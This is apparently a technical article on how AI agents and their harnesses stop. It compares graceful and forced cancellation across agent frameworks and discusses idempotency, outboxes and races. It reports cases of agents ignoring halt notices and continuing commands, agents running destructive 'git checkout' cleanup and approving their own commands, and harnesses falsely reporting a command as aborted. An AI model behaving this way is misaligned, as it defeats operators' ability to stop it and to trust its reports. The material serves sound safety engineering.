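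Stripe's software libraries can generate idempotency keys automatically, which covers retries within a single call. But if the key exists only in the harness's memory, it is lost when SIGKILL ends the harness. The restarted harness would generate a new key, and Stripe would treat the repeated request as a new refund. Stripe therefore tells developers whose retries span a restart to generate the key themselves and save it.

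Keys also expire. In the first version of its API, Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, a repeated request can run as a new one. If someone kills an agent on Friday evening and restarts it on Monday, resending the refund is no longer safe, even with the saved key. In the second version, keys last 30 days.

The two versions also treat failures differently, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. The first version returns the saved response to every repeat, even a 500 error, so retrying protects against a second refund but may never reveal whether the original refund happened. The second version doesn't repeat work that succeeded, and tries to complete work that failed partway.

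### Asking the service

When retrying is unsafe or uninformative, the harness can check whether the original request took effect. This works best if the harness put its own reference, such as the number of the account closure, in that request. Stripe, for example, lets callers attach such references to the objects they create, so a restarted harness can look through recent refunds for one with that reference.

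Finding the refund confirms that it was created, but not finding it is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the original request may still be running and could create the refund a moment later. Stripe also sends notifications when objects are created or changed, and these can arrive after the original request has failed. If it is still unclear what happened, Stripe tells developers to contact its support staff before repeating the operation.

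This remedy works only if the service keeps records that the harness can search. If an email service offers neither idempotency keys nor a list of sent messages, the harness must risk either sending the email twice or not sending it at all. For a notice that an account has closed, sending it twice is probably the smaller mistake.

### The outbox

Idempotency keys protect a single request, but a kill can also fall between a database change and the message that should accompany it. If the harness deletes a row before emailing the customer, a kill between the two steps may mean the email is never sent. If it sends the email first, the customer may be told about a deletion that never happened.

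An *outbox* closes this gap by storing the message in the same database as the data. Particular Software, which makes messaging tools, describes it as a way to get all-or-nothing behaviour from a database and a message queue together. For the account closure, the steps are:

1. In one transaction, the harness deletes the customer's row and adds the email to an outbox table.
2. The transaction commits, which makes both changes permanent together.
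3. A separate program, the sender, reads the outbox and sends the email.
4. The sender marks the email as sent.

If a kill arrives before the commit, the row is still there and the outbox is empty. If it arrives afterwards, the email waits in the outbox until the sender can send it. If the kill arrives after the sender has sent the email but before it has recorded doing so, the restarted sender sends the email again. The outbox makes a missing email unlikely but allows an occasional duplicate, so each message needs an idempotency key, such as its number in the outbox. Gray described much the same arrangement in 1981, in a system that logged real actions, carried them out only after the transaction committed, and numbered them so that it could discard duplicates.

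Killing the agent doesn't stop the sender, which will go on delivering whatever the agent had queued in the outbox. If the agent was closing the wrong accounts, the operator should stop the sender as well. Emails still in the outbox are rows in a database, so the operator can delete them before customers see them.

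## How do agent frameworks implement the two?

Many developers build a harness on a *framework*, a library that supplies the agent loop and functions for stopping it. Frameworks usually offer a gentler stop that waits for a safe point and an abrupt one that doesn't. The abrupt stop cuts off the model, but it often only sends a stop request to a tool that is already running. Like a stop button, both usually work only if the harness itself is working.

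### Safe points in the loop

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, offers unusually fine control over when an agent stops. It comes from CloudWeGo, an open-source project started by ByteDance. According to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a caller can choose from three modes:

- *CancelImmediate* interrupts the agent without waiting for a safe point.
- *CancelAfterChatModel* lets the current model request finish.
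- *CancelAfterToolCalls* lets all the current tool calls finish.

A caller can also combine the two waiting modes, and the agent then stops at whichever safe point comes first.

Suppose a stop arrives at second 6.5 of the account closure, halfway through the refund. CancelImmediate abandons the refund, leaving its outcome unknown. CancelAfterToolCalls stops the agent at second 7, when the payment service has replied. CancelAfterChatModel presumably stops the agent at second 11, after the model finishes its next reply and before the agent deletes the row. If the stop had arrived at second 3, CancelAfterChatModel would have stopped the agent at second 6, before the refund. None of the modes waits until second 16, when the account closure is complete.

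A safe point may never come if a tool or a model request hangs, so CloudWeGo advises developers to always set a timeout with the waiting modes. When the timeout expires, Eino escalates to CancelImmediate and returns a specific error, so the caller can tell a clean stop from an escalated one. A five-second timeout would be just long enough for the wait from second 6.5 to second 11, but it would cut off a 20-minute test run almost every time.

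Eino also has a *TurnLoop*, which keeps an agent available between messages. CloudWeGo's *Chapter 11* explains that calling "Stop()" on a TurnLoop without options waits for the whole turn to end, so an agent working through a batch of accounts would first finish every remaining account. The *WithGraceful* option stops the agent at the next safe point, and *WithImmediate* cancels the turn at once. WithGraceful has no timeout, but the caller can use a version that has one or call "Stop()" again with WithImmediate, as one of CloudWeGo's examples does after three seconds.

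The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, has the opposite default. OpenAI's *ストリーミング*, the Japanese edition of its guide to streaming, explains that `cancel()` stops a run immediately unless the caller adds `mode="after_turn"`. With that setting, the run stops at the end of the current turn, which is a single step, so a stop requested at second 6.5 would take effect at second 7. In OpenAI's newer Agents API, a service that runs agents on behalf of other programs, a "turn" is a whole cycle of work, so waiting for one to end could take hours.

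LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of *nodes*, which are functions such as one that calls the model and one that runs its tools. It runs the nodes in rounds called *supersteps*, and nodes in the same round can run in parallel. LangChain's *requestDrain* specifies that a *drain*, the gentler way to stop a run, ends it at the next superstep boundary without cancelling work in progress. The Python library has had this feature since version 1.2, according to LangChain's *RunControl*.

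LangChain's *GraphDrained* gives SIGTERM as an example of a reason to drain a run. LangGraph then saves a checkpoint so the run can resume later. But a drain doesn't interrupt a node, so a node that needs another minute will outlast Kubernetes' default grace period of 30 seconds, and SIGKILL will end it partway. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes a timeout that developers can use to limit each attempt at a node. But after a timeout, LangGraph's retry policy may run the node again, which would repeat any refund the node had already issued unless the request was idempotent.

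Another framework, Agno, provides "cancel_run()", which records the request and stops the run at the next place where the code checks for it. Two versions of its documentation differ on what this guarantees. In one, Agno says that operations finish cleanly "without leaving resources in an inconsistent state". The other, *Cancelling a Run*, warns that cancellation doesn't roll back external side effects. The warning is the safer guide, because an agent that is closing an account and stops cleanly after issuing a refund still leaves the account half closed.

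### New messages as stops

In some frameworks, a new message from the user can end the current work without any decision by the model. Eino calls this *preemption*. In a single operation, Eino queues the urgent message and cancels the current turn at a safe point. It then starts a new turn. If Summer Yue's messages had gone to an agent set up this way, the first would have ended the turn that was deleting her email. The model would then have received her message in a new turn, still with access to its tools, so it could in principle have started deleting again.

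LangGraph's server lets the developer choose what happens when a second message arrives during a run. According to LangChain's *How to cancel a run*, the server can queue the message, reject it, interrupt the existing run, or roll that run back. In OpenAI's Agents API, a message sent during a turn steers the turn but doesn't end it. A user who types "stop" there is relying on the model to stop, unless the application turns that word into a cancel event.

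Closing the app doesn't necessarily stop the agent. In OpenAI's Agents API, a turn keeps running even if the connection that displays it is lost. LangGraph's server can cancel a run when the client disconnects, if the developer requested this when starting or joining the run. Cancelling on disconnect helps when a user gives up on a question, but it could also end a long job because of a weak phone signal.

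### Tools caught by an abrupt stop

An abrupt stop in Eino cancels the turn's *context*, an object that Go programs use to pass a cancellation signal from one function to another. Go cannot end a running function from outside, so a tool has to check for the signal. CloudWeGo's sample agent does this by waiting for half a second or until the signal arrives, whichever is sooner. A tool that does not check keeps running after the framework has stopped waiting for it.

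In Python, when the Agents SDK cancels a run immediately, it cancels the background task that runs the loop. Python then raises an error inside that task at the next point where it waits for something, such as a network reply. A tool that is busy calculating, or that runs in a separate thread, doesn't receive the error. If the tool was waiting for the payment service, the error ends only the wait, and the refund's outcome remains unknown.

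In Google's Agent Development Kit, an ordinary agent checks for a cancellation signal between steps and while a reply is arriving, and a looping agent checks between rounds. The kit also passes the signal to the software that contacts the Gemini model, and that software drops the request in progress. Remote tools that the agent has called receive the signal too, but the developer of each tool decides how it responds.

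Cutting off the model mid-reply can leave a tool call incomplete. The Claude Agent SDK lets other programs use the same harness as Claude Code. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers to treat a tool call's input as incomplete if the message ends while that call is still open. A program that ignored this advice might delete the folder "/data" when the full instruction was to delete "/data/old".

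The SDK's "interrupt()" function sends the harness a request to end the current turn, after which the session can continue. In the TypeScript version, "close()" also ends the harness's process. This is closer to a forced stop than anything in Eino or OpenAI's SDK, because the harness runs in a separate process from the program that ends it. As with any killed process, a command the harness had started could survive as an orphaned process.

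### Cleanup after cancellation

Unlike SIGKILL, a framework's abrupt stop usually gives a program a chance to clean up, but the caller has to allow time for it. In the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK, a program stops a run by sending an abort signal. OpenAI's *Streaming* tells developers to then wait for the stream to complete, because the SDK may still be saving the conversation or finishing other work. A program that cancels the run and exits immediately could lose the record of the last step, even though the run itself stopped correctly.

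LangGraph's server has a similar delay. By default, a request to cancel returns before the run has ended, so a program that checks immediately may find the run still "running". With the option *wait=True*, the request doesn't return until cancellation is complete. A developer starting a replacement agent on the same files should use that option, since otherwise both agents might edit the files at once.

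Cleanup is less certain in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents that take turns replying. To stop a team abruptly, the caller triggers a *cancellation token*, an object that it passes in at the start and can trigger at any time. *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* warns that triggering the token may put the team in an inconsistent state and may not reset the *termination condition*, the rule that determines when the team stops. If the rule is to stop after three messages, a count left over from the cancelled run could presumably end the next run early.

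In AutoGen's code, the caller receives a cancellation error instead of a result when the token fires. AutoGen then waits for its message system to become idle and discards any messages the caller hasn't yet read. For a graceful stop, the developers recommend *ExternalTermination*, a condition the caller can set from outside. It takes effect once the current agent has finished its reply. The caller then gets a normal result, with the team's messages and the reason for stopping, and can continue the old task by running the team again without a new one.

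AutoGen also has an experimental "pause()", which calls a pause function on each agent and leaves the run open. The pause affects only agents that implement that function.

Microsoft has put AutoGen in maintenance mode and directs new projects to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Workflows there run in supersteps, as in LangGraph, and can save a checkpoint at the end of each one. In the .NET version, a component of the workflow can request a halt at the end of the current superstep, and the caller can cancel with a .NET cancellation token. The new framework keeps AutoGen's two kinds of stop, but its graceful stop happens at a fixed point where the workflow's state can be saved.

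### Sub-agents

An agent can give part of its work to a sub-agent, and frameworks differ on whether a stop reaches the sub-agent by default. Eino's cancel function affects only the main agent unless the option *WithRecursive* extends it to sub-agents that run as tools. CloudWeGo advises, "When in doubt, don't add it." In TurnLoop, by contrast, immediate and graceful stops both reach sub-agents automatically, but a preemption does so only if it has a timeout.

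Google's kit passes the signal to sub-agents without a special option. According to Anthropic, each agent in its hosted sessions has its own conversation *thread*, and an interrupt stops every active thread unless the caller names one. That is the better default in an emergency, because the person interrupting may not know which sub-agent is doing the damage. Stopping only one agent makes more sense when the others have useful work to finish.

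OpenAI's Agents API reports the end of each sub-agent's turn separately. OpenAI's sample code checks whether a "cancelled" event belongs to the main agent before treating the work as over. Without that check, a program could report that everything had stopped when only one sub-agent had stopped. OpenAI also says that a turn marked "completed" doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded.

### Saved state and resuming

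What an agent can resume after a stop depends on what the framework saved and when. Eino's TurnLoop saves checkpoints only if the developer supplied a storage system and a session identifier. When a loop starts with the same identifier, it looks for a checkpoint. If the previous loop stopped during a turn, Eino passes the application three lists of messages: those the agent was working on, those it hadn't reached, and those that are new. The application decides what to process first. If the loop stopped between turns, Eino puts the unprocessed messages back in the queue.

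TurnLoop appears to save its checkpoint as it exits, since it has an option to skip the checkpoint "on this exit". If so, a SIGKILL would leave no checkpoint of the current turn. Candea and Fox warned against this kind of dependence on a clean shutdown. CloudWeGo's sample code also keeps its checkpoints in memory, so they would be lost when the process ends. For real use, CloudWeGo recommends a database or similar storage.

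Eino can also interrupt a graph of functions from outside, for example when a machine is shutting down. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino*, this saves the state so that the work can resume later. The interrupted function runs again from its start, so any side effect it had already produced may happen twice.

LangGraph saves checkpoints during a run, and its server lets the caller cancel the run in two ways. The default, *interrupt*, stops the run but keeps its record and checkpoints, so the state after the last completed step remains available. The other, *rollback*, deletes the run and its checkpoints and returns the conversation to its earlier state. LangChain recommends rollback for discarding "a run and its effects", but this option removes only the effects in LangGraph's own storage. If the agent had refunded a customer, rollback would delete the record of the refund without reversing it.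 Interrupt is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs to compensate for an agent's mistakes.

In LangGraph, "interrupt" is also the name of a function that pauses a run to wait for a person. LangChain explains that when the run resumes, the node containing the pause starts again from its first line. If a node refunds a customer and then pauses for approval to delete the account, it will send the refund again once the person approves.

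LangChain gives several ways to avoid duplicate side effects when a paused agent resumes. Developers can put side effects after the pause, move them to a separate node, or make them idempotent. After a long pause, the code should also recheck external conditions, such as prices or stock levels, before acting, because they may have changed. Developers should not put repeated pauses in a loop inside one node, because each resume replays all the earlier rounds.

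The Agents SDK treats a cancelled turn as unfinished. To continue it in JavaScript, a developer passes the saved state back to the same agent without adding a new user message. OpenAI explains that this keeps the turn count correct and reuses any conversation identifier in the saved state. In Python, a program that manages its own history has to do something similar after an "after_turn" stop, because the harness may have run a tool but not yet given the model the result.

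In the Agents API, cancelling a turn leaves the session and its earlier work available. Deleting the session removes it from the API, though OpenAI notes that physical cleanup may continue afterward. An operator who wants to stop an agent and then investigate should cancel the turn and keep the session.

### Durable execution engines

A *durable execution engine* is a server that records each completed step of a program, so that another machine can continue the program if the first one fails. Temporal is one such engine. In its *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent loop runs as a *workflow*, and each model call runs as an *activity*, a separate unit of work whose result Temporal records. If the machine running the workflow restarts, Temporal replays the workflow's code using the recorded results instead of repeating finished model calls. OpenAI lists two similar engines that work with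 its SDK, Restate and DBOS.

Temporal calls its graceful stop *cancel* and its forced stop *terminate*. Cancel sends a request to the workflow, whose code can then clean up, for instance by running a saga's compensations, or ignore the request. Terminate closes the workflow on Temporal's server without running any more of its code, so it works even if the workflow is stuck or the machine running it has disappeared.

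If the account-closing agent ran on Temporal, cancelling it after the refund would give it a chance to reverse the refund, while terminating it would leave the customer with both the refund and the duplicate account. An activity that is already running can outlast either stop, because it receives a cancellation only when it reports its progress to the server, which long activities normally do at intervals. An activity that never reports can run to completion even though the server lists the workflow as terminated.

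Restate makes the same division between *cancel* and *kill*. Cancelling a piece of work sends a cancellation down its tree of calls, and an error then travels back up, letting each function run its compensation. Killing the work ends the whole tree without compensation and may leave inconsistent data, so it is meant for when cancelling has failed. Neither affects calls that the program sent without waiting for a reply.

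These engines come closer than most agent frameworks to the operating system's distinction between SIGTERM and SIGKILL, because the server that forces the stop is separate from the program it stops. But unlike SIGKILL, Temporal's terminate ends only the workflow on its server, not the process on the machine, so an operator may still have to kill that process to stop a tool that is doing damage.

### Cancelling across protocols

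Agents often use tools that run on someone else's machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools, and a harness that uses it can cancel a request by sending the tool's server a notification. In the protocol's November 2025 version, the server should stop the work and send no result, but it may ignore the notification if it has already finished or can't stop. The server doesn't acknowledge the notification, and the harness should ignore any result that arrives after sending it.

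That rule works well for a search the user no longer needs, but it causes problems for a refund. If no reply arrives, the server may have stopped in time or may still be working. If a late reply does confirm the refund, a harness that follows the rule discards the only direct evidence of what happened. A careful harness would record the late reply without passing it to the model, or check with the payment service afterwards.

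The same version of MCP has experimental *tasks* for long-running work, and the server does respond to a request to cancel one. It marks the task as cancelled and should try to stop the work. The task keeps that status even if the work finishes, so a cancelled task can still have had its full effect.

The Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent give a task to another agent, perhaps at another company. The first agent can ask the second to cancel the task, and the second must try but need not succeed. It returns either the task's current state or an error if the task can't be cancelled. The protocol has no forced stop, which is reasonable, since companies are unlikely to let outsiders kill programs on their servers.

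### Shared choices and different defaults

The frameworks use much the same safe points. A graceful stop usually waits for a boundary between steps, or between supersteps in a graph, and lets running tools finish. Most frameworks can also save enough state to resume. None can undo a side effect in an outside service unless a developer has written compensation code.

| System | Gentler stop | Abrupt stop | A tool running at an abrupt stop | State kept |
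|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eino | At the next safe point or the end of the turn | CancelImmediate | Receives a signal | Checkpoint, if the developer set up storage |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | "after_turn", at the end of the step | "cancel()", the default | Receives a signal | State of the unfinished turn |
| OpenAI Agents API | One cancel event, with no choice of timing | No separate option | Unspecified | Session and earlier work |
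| AutoGen | ExternalTermination, after the current reply | Cancellation token | Receives the token | May be inconsistent after the token |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Halt at the end of the superstep | Cancellation token | Receives the token | Checkpoint after each superstep, if enabled |
| LangGraph | Drain, at the end of the superstep | Cancel the run | The worker stops executing the run | Checkpoints, unless the caller chose rollback |
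| Claude Agent SDK | "interrupt()" | "close()" | May become an orphan | Record of the session |
| Temporal | Cancel, with cleanup | Terminate, without cleanup | Can keep running | History of completed steps |
| Restate | Cancel, with cleanup | Kill, without cleanup | Can keep running | Data the program had already stored |

Agent frameworks differ more in their defaults than in the options they offer. Called without options, "cancel()" in OpenAI's Agents SDK can abandon a refund halfway, while "Stop()" in Eino's TurnLoop can let an agent close hundreds more accounts. A developer who switches frameworks and assumes the defaults are the same could make either mistake. Eino can also move from the gentler stop to the abrupt one by itself, but a caller using the Agents SDK's "after_turn" mode has to keep its own timer and call "cancel()" again.

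A developer can also move the safe point by combining several tool calls into one. If the refund, the deletion and the email are separate calls, a framework can stop the agent between any two of them. If one tool does all three, a stop that waits for tool calls to finish won't leave the account half closed unless the tool itself fails. Combining the calls also cuts the time from the start of the refund to the end of the email from ten seconds to about two, because the model no longer runs between steps. However, this means the model can't catch a problem after the refund, and an abrupt stop can still interrupt the tool partway.

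## What can go wrong with a graceful stop?

A graceful stop can fail even when the model cooperates. The harness may start another tool call just after the request arrives, or record a command as stopped while it is still running. It may also wait for a safe point that never comes. (Some models disregard the request, which is a separate problem.)

Joshi catalogues such failures in 30 *decision cards*. Each card covers one decision a harness developer has to make, such as how a turn ends. It lists the options and their drawbacks, a rule the harness should meet, and a test for that rule. The rules contain 83 clauses, of which Joshi marked 56 as tested in Crewroom, 12 as believed, and 15 as open, meaning unresolved or false.

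Most of the cards come from faults Joshi ran into while building Crewroom. Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand but did not record their versions, so nobody can check those comparisons. When Joshi applied a checklist based on the cards to Crewroom, 11 of the 30 items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. One counterexample was enough to fail an item. Only one person rated the items, most scenarios ran only once, and a scripted program stood in for the model. Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own software, so the failures are probably real, but they don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

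### Five requirements for a stop

The card on stopping, S2, has five clauses:

| Once the harness has accepted a stop | Result in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| (a) No tool starts, and the harness creates no model request | Passed |
| (b) The harness withdraws every open approval request | Passed |
| (c) Sub-agents stop and report who stopped them | Passed |
| (d) The model later receives only true information about the stop | Failed |
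| (e) The process runs its session-end hooks and exits with the correct code | Failed |

An *approval request* asks a person to allow a tool call before it runs. A *hook* is a program the user has set to run at a fixed point, such as the end of a session. An *exit code* is a number a process returns to whatever started it, and 0 normally means success.

Clauses (d) and (e) failed in Joshi's Ctrl-C test. Crewroom reported a command as aborted while the command ran to completion. In all three runs, the command's side effect took place, and Crewroom then exited with code 0. Clause (a) held because Crewroom sent no further model request.

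Both false reports could cause further damage. If the command had been issuing a refund, the agent's record would show the refund as aborted even though the customer had received it, and an agent resuming from that record might pay the customer again. A script that runs the agent and then publishes its work would treat exit code 0 as success and publish the result of an interrupted run.

None of the five clauses requires a running command to end. Joshi treats this as a design choice in which the harness can either kill the command's process group and lose partial work, or leave background work running and tell the model. Crewroom left the command running but recorded that it had stopped. Killing Crewroom did end the command, so in this case the forced stop worked better than the graceful one.

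For clause (d), Joshi recommends separate messages for a call that never ran, a call that didn't finish, and an approval request that closed without anyone refusing it. *Agentao* (2026), by contrast, describes a harness, embeddable in other programs, that responds to both denied and cancelled calls by telling the model not to retry the denied action by other means. That instruction makes sense after a refusal, but it could mislead the model after a stop. If someone stops the account-closing agent to restart the machine, the resumed agent might treat the interrupted email as forbidden and never send it.

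### Side effects after the stop

Other harnesses can also report a stop too early. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks using small programs that contained no model. Each program started a tool, then cancelled the run or let a deadline pass. Khan imposed the deadline from outside if the framework had no timeout. Khan then recorded whether the tool's side effect still happened after the framework had reported the stop.

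| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a separate thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Side effect happened | No side effect | Side effect happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Side effect happened | Not tested | No side effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Side effect happened | No side effect | Side effect happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Side effect happened | No side effect | No side effect with an asynchronous tool |
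| CrewAI | Side effect happened | Not tested | Side effect happened, and only then did CrewAI report the timeout |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Side effect happened | Side effect happened |

In Python, a cancellation can interrupt an *asynchronous* tool, which gives up control whenever it waits for something, but not a tool running on a separate thread. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt a waiting function. Whether a refund stops may therefore depend on how a developer wrote the refund tool, and the person pressing the stop button is unlikely to know how it was written.

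OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow developers to set a timeout on a synchronous tool, because it couldn't enforce one. This is inconvenient, but developers find out while writing the program rather than after a payment has gone through. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations, according to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026).

Khan found the same fault in Temporal. An activity that never reported its progress completed its side effect after the caller had received the cancellation. When the same activity did report its progress, it stopped in time.

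### Races between a stop and the next call

A *race* is a fault that depends on which of two events happens first. Suppose the harness checks for a stop once per step, just before it contacts the model. In the account closure, it checks at second 7, and the user presses stop at second 9. The model's reply arrives at second 11 with a call to delete the customer's row. The harness deletes the row because its next check isn't until second 11.2.

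Joshi recommends checking before every tool call and every model request. Those checks would have saved the row. They matter more when one reply contains several calls. If the reply had asked for 20 deletions, a harness that checked only once per step would have carried out all of them.

Even then, a stop could arrive between the check and the start of the call. The harness can close this gap with a lock that prevents it from accepting a stop while it is starting a call. No call can then start after the harness has accepted a stop.

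Retries can cause a similar fault. When a model request fails, the harness often waits a few seconds before trying again. If its code treats a stop during that wait as another failure, it may resend the request or switch to a backup model. A stop can also come too early. Joshi describes a run that received a kill signal after taking its lock but before installing its signal handler, which left the lock in place and a command still running.

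Races are hard to find by testing because they depend on small differences in timing. Joshi's tests stop Crewroom at various points in a turn, including while a reply is arriving and during a retry wait, and repeat two of the cases 30 times. They count requests by sequence number because two events can happen in the same millisecond. One stop test still failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

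### Late approvals

An approval request can stay open after the turn that produced it has ended. Suppose an agent asks for permission to refund $300, and the user presses stop instead of answering. If the question stays on the screen, someone may press "Allow" a minute later, and the harness may issue the refund even though the turn is over. Clause (b) prevents this by withdrawing the request, so the harness refuses any later answer.

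The harness also has to match each answer to the right request. If it keeps only one "current" request, a late answer about the refund could approve a deletion that came up afterwards. Joshi recommends giving each request its own identifier, although Crewroom had this only as a written design. If a request is still open at shutdown, the closing process may answer "cancel", which the model later receives as a refusal by the user.

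While one tool call waits for approval, others in the same step may still run. Five of the six frameworks that Khan tested can ask for approval before a tool runs, and in all five the request paused only its own call. An email announcing a refund could go out while the refund was still waiting for approval, and refusing the refund or stopping the agent would not bring the email back. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's review only after the tool has run.

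Khan then ran four live models in LangGraph, and a side effect happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had chosen the tasks to provoke the fault, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. On an independent benchmark, models usually made consequential calls one at a time, so the fault may be uncommon in ordinary use even though the frameworks do nothing to prevent it.

### Safe points that never come

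A harness that waits for a safe point can be delayed by whatever it is waiting for. In one of Joshi's tests, the program standing in for the model never replied, and Crewroom's turn was still open when the test ended after 1,000 seconds. A stop that waited for the model's reply would have waited at least as long. In another test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and held the turn open for 45 seconds.

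An unanswered approval request can also keep an agent from reaching the safe point. Joshi looked at how five harnesses handled such requests, and four of them waited without a limit. This is reasonable, because a harness that times out after ten minutes is answering for the person. But a stop that waits for the current step to finish may then never take effect unless it first withdraws the request.

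Sometimes the stop works but the cause of the hang remains. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a Codex user stopped a stalled compaction, but their next message started it again. People's interventions fully contained the problem in six of the 30 incidents, partly contained it in eight and failed in another eight. In the rest, nobody intervened or the result is unknown. Yan chose incidents with detailed records, so these figures are not failure rates.

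A grace period followed by a forced stop limits the wait. But if the forced stop only calls a framework's cancel function, a tool on a separate thread may still keep running.

### How often people interrupt agents

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In Claude Code, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Users much more often let the agent finish before objecting, which they did after about 46% of turns.

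According to Anthropic's figures, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, so they may be relying on interruptions instead of approvals.

Many interruptions come just as the agent is about to act. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one that ends Claude Code's planning mode, though that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. They infer that users often read the plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. A stop at that moment leaves nothing to clean up, provided the harness doesn't start the first edit before it handles the stop request.

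The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half. The wait for a turn to end is therefore usually short, but one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. People who press stop probably wait longer than the median suggests, because a long turn gives them more time to notice a problem.

These developers were early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of Entire, the company whose tool recorded them. The data may also be missing sessions where the user completely abandoned the agent's work, which could include some of the most serious interruptions. The interruption rate doesn't separate emergencies from ordinary changes of mind.

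### Cleanup as new action

A model that receives a stop request may try to tidy up before it stops. Each tidying action is another step, with its own model request and tool call, and can go wrong like any other step. In one of Yan's incidents, a user typed "STOP" after Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran "git checkout" to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. That command can discard uncommitted changes, including the user's own.

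A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described a similar case in a Google forum post titled *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics (how can an AI Panic)*. Apparently nobody had asked the agent to stop. It ran the same command to undo its own bad code, which destroyed the user's uncommitted work. By its own account, the agent had marked the command as safe to run without approval.

The harness can cause the same kind of failure without involving the model. Two users of the code editor Cursor reported losing work when they pressed its stop button. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, the user stopped the agent after half an hour and lost every change since the last prompt. In *When stopped during file edit, all chat changes get rejected*, the user stopped the agent in the middle of an edit, expecting to lose only that edit, but lost the chat's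 changes to every file. People who have lost work this way may hesitate to press the button in an emergency.

Tidying up can also make unfinished work permanent. Baumann and colleagues found that uninterrupted turns most often ended with Git commands, which commit the agent's work or send it to a shared server. A model asked to finish early might commit or share code that doesn't work yet, and other developers could then build on it.

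If the agent is faulty, cleanup gives it more time to do damage. Suppose the account-closing agent has picked the wrong customer, and a stop request reaches the model at second 9. So far the agent has only sent a refund, which the company can charge back. If the model decides to finish closing the account, it deletes the row and emails the customer within seven seconds. Reversing the refund instead might be no safer, because the model would rely on the same information that led it to the wrong customer. A saga's compensations carry less of this risk, because a developer writes them in advance and can test them.

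A harness could let the model write a closing summary but refuse any further tool calls. Crewroom already does something similar, as Joshi describes. When a run reaches its limit on calls, time or spending, Crewroom refuses the next call and tells the model to wrap up with what it has. After a stop, the summary could list the accounts the agent left half closed. Writing it would require one more model request, which clause (a) forbids, and someone would still have to repair the accounts.

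## Do models stop when they are asked to?

Some models stop when someone asks them to, and others acknowledge the request but keep working. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured this by interrupting agents during a routine server check. Two OpenAI models never stopped, while a Google model stopped in four trials out of five.

### A halt during a server check

Each agent had one tool, which ran commands on a remote server. The agent had to report the server's disk usage, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. It chose which commands to run, typically four. After the first or second command, Munirathinam sent a halt notice, which told any AI agent to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

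In half of the trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server's owner could put it without any access to the harness. In the other half, it arrived as a separate message in the conversation, much as a user's "stop" would. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together were:

| Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| In a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
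| As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

After the halt notice, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, nearly all that remained of the check. When the notice came as a message, they tended to finish the commands, write the summary and only then mention the halt, sometimes with an apology. Operators should therefore look at a model's tool calls to see whether it has stopped, because a polite acknowledgement is no evidence either way.

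Munirathinam then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the halt notice in the output of the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials and mentioned the notice in 19, so in at least three trials it mentioned the notice but carried on. It completed the whole check in all ten trials without a notice, so the 16 stops were not just cases of it finishing early. GPT-4o-mini, which Munirathinam retested for comparison, stopped in none of 20 trials.

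With 20 trials per model, the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 56% to 94%, and the one for GPT-4o-mini runs from 0% to 17%. The difference between the models is still too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to know what the failures mean for more serious work. The two or three remaining commands only read information, and a person asked to stop at that point might also finish first. The notice explicitly ruled that out, so the models did fail to comply, but nobody was worse off. An agent with 20 deletions left might be more likely to stop, or it might not, and a longer task could make an agent more or less inclined to finish. Newer models have also replaced all three models tested.

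These agents merely carried on with their work, but in other tests some models have interfered with shutdown.

### Requests to stay out

Munirathinam also tested a request that arrives before any work has begun. When the agent logged in to check the server's disk space, a notice told it that the server did not allow automated access and that it should disconnect. Three of the four models that reliably read this notice also took part in the halt tests:

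| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |

A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the notice in three of 20 trials and did not withdraw in any of those three. In most of the other 17, it produced garbled output and never connected, so these failures were not disobedience.

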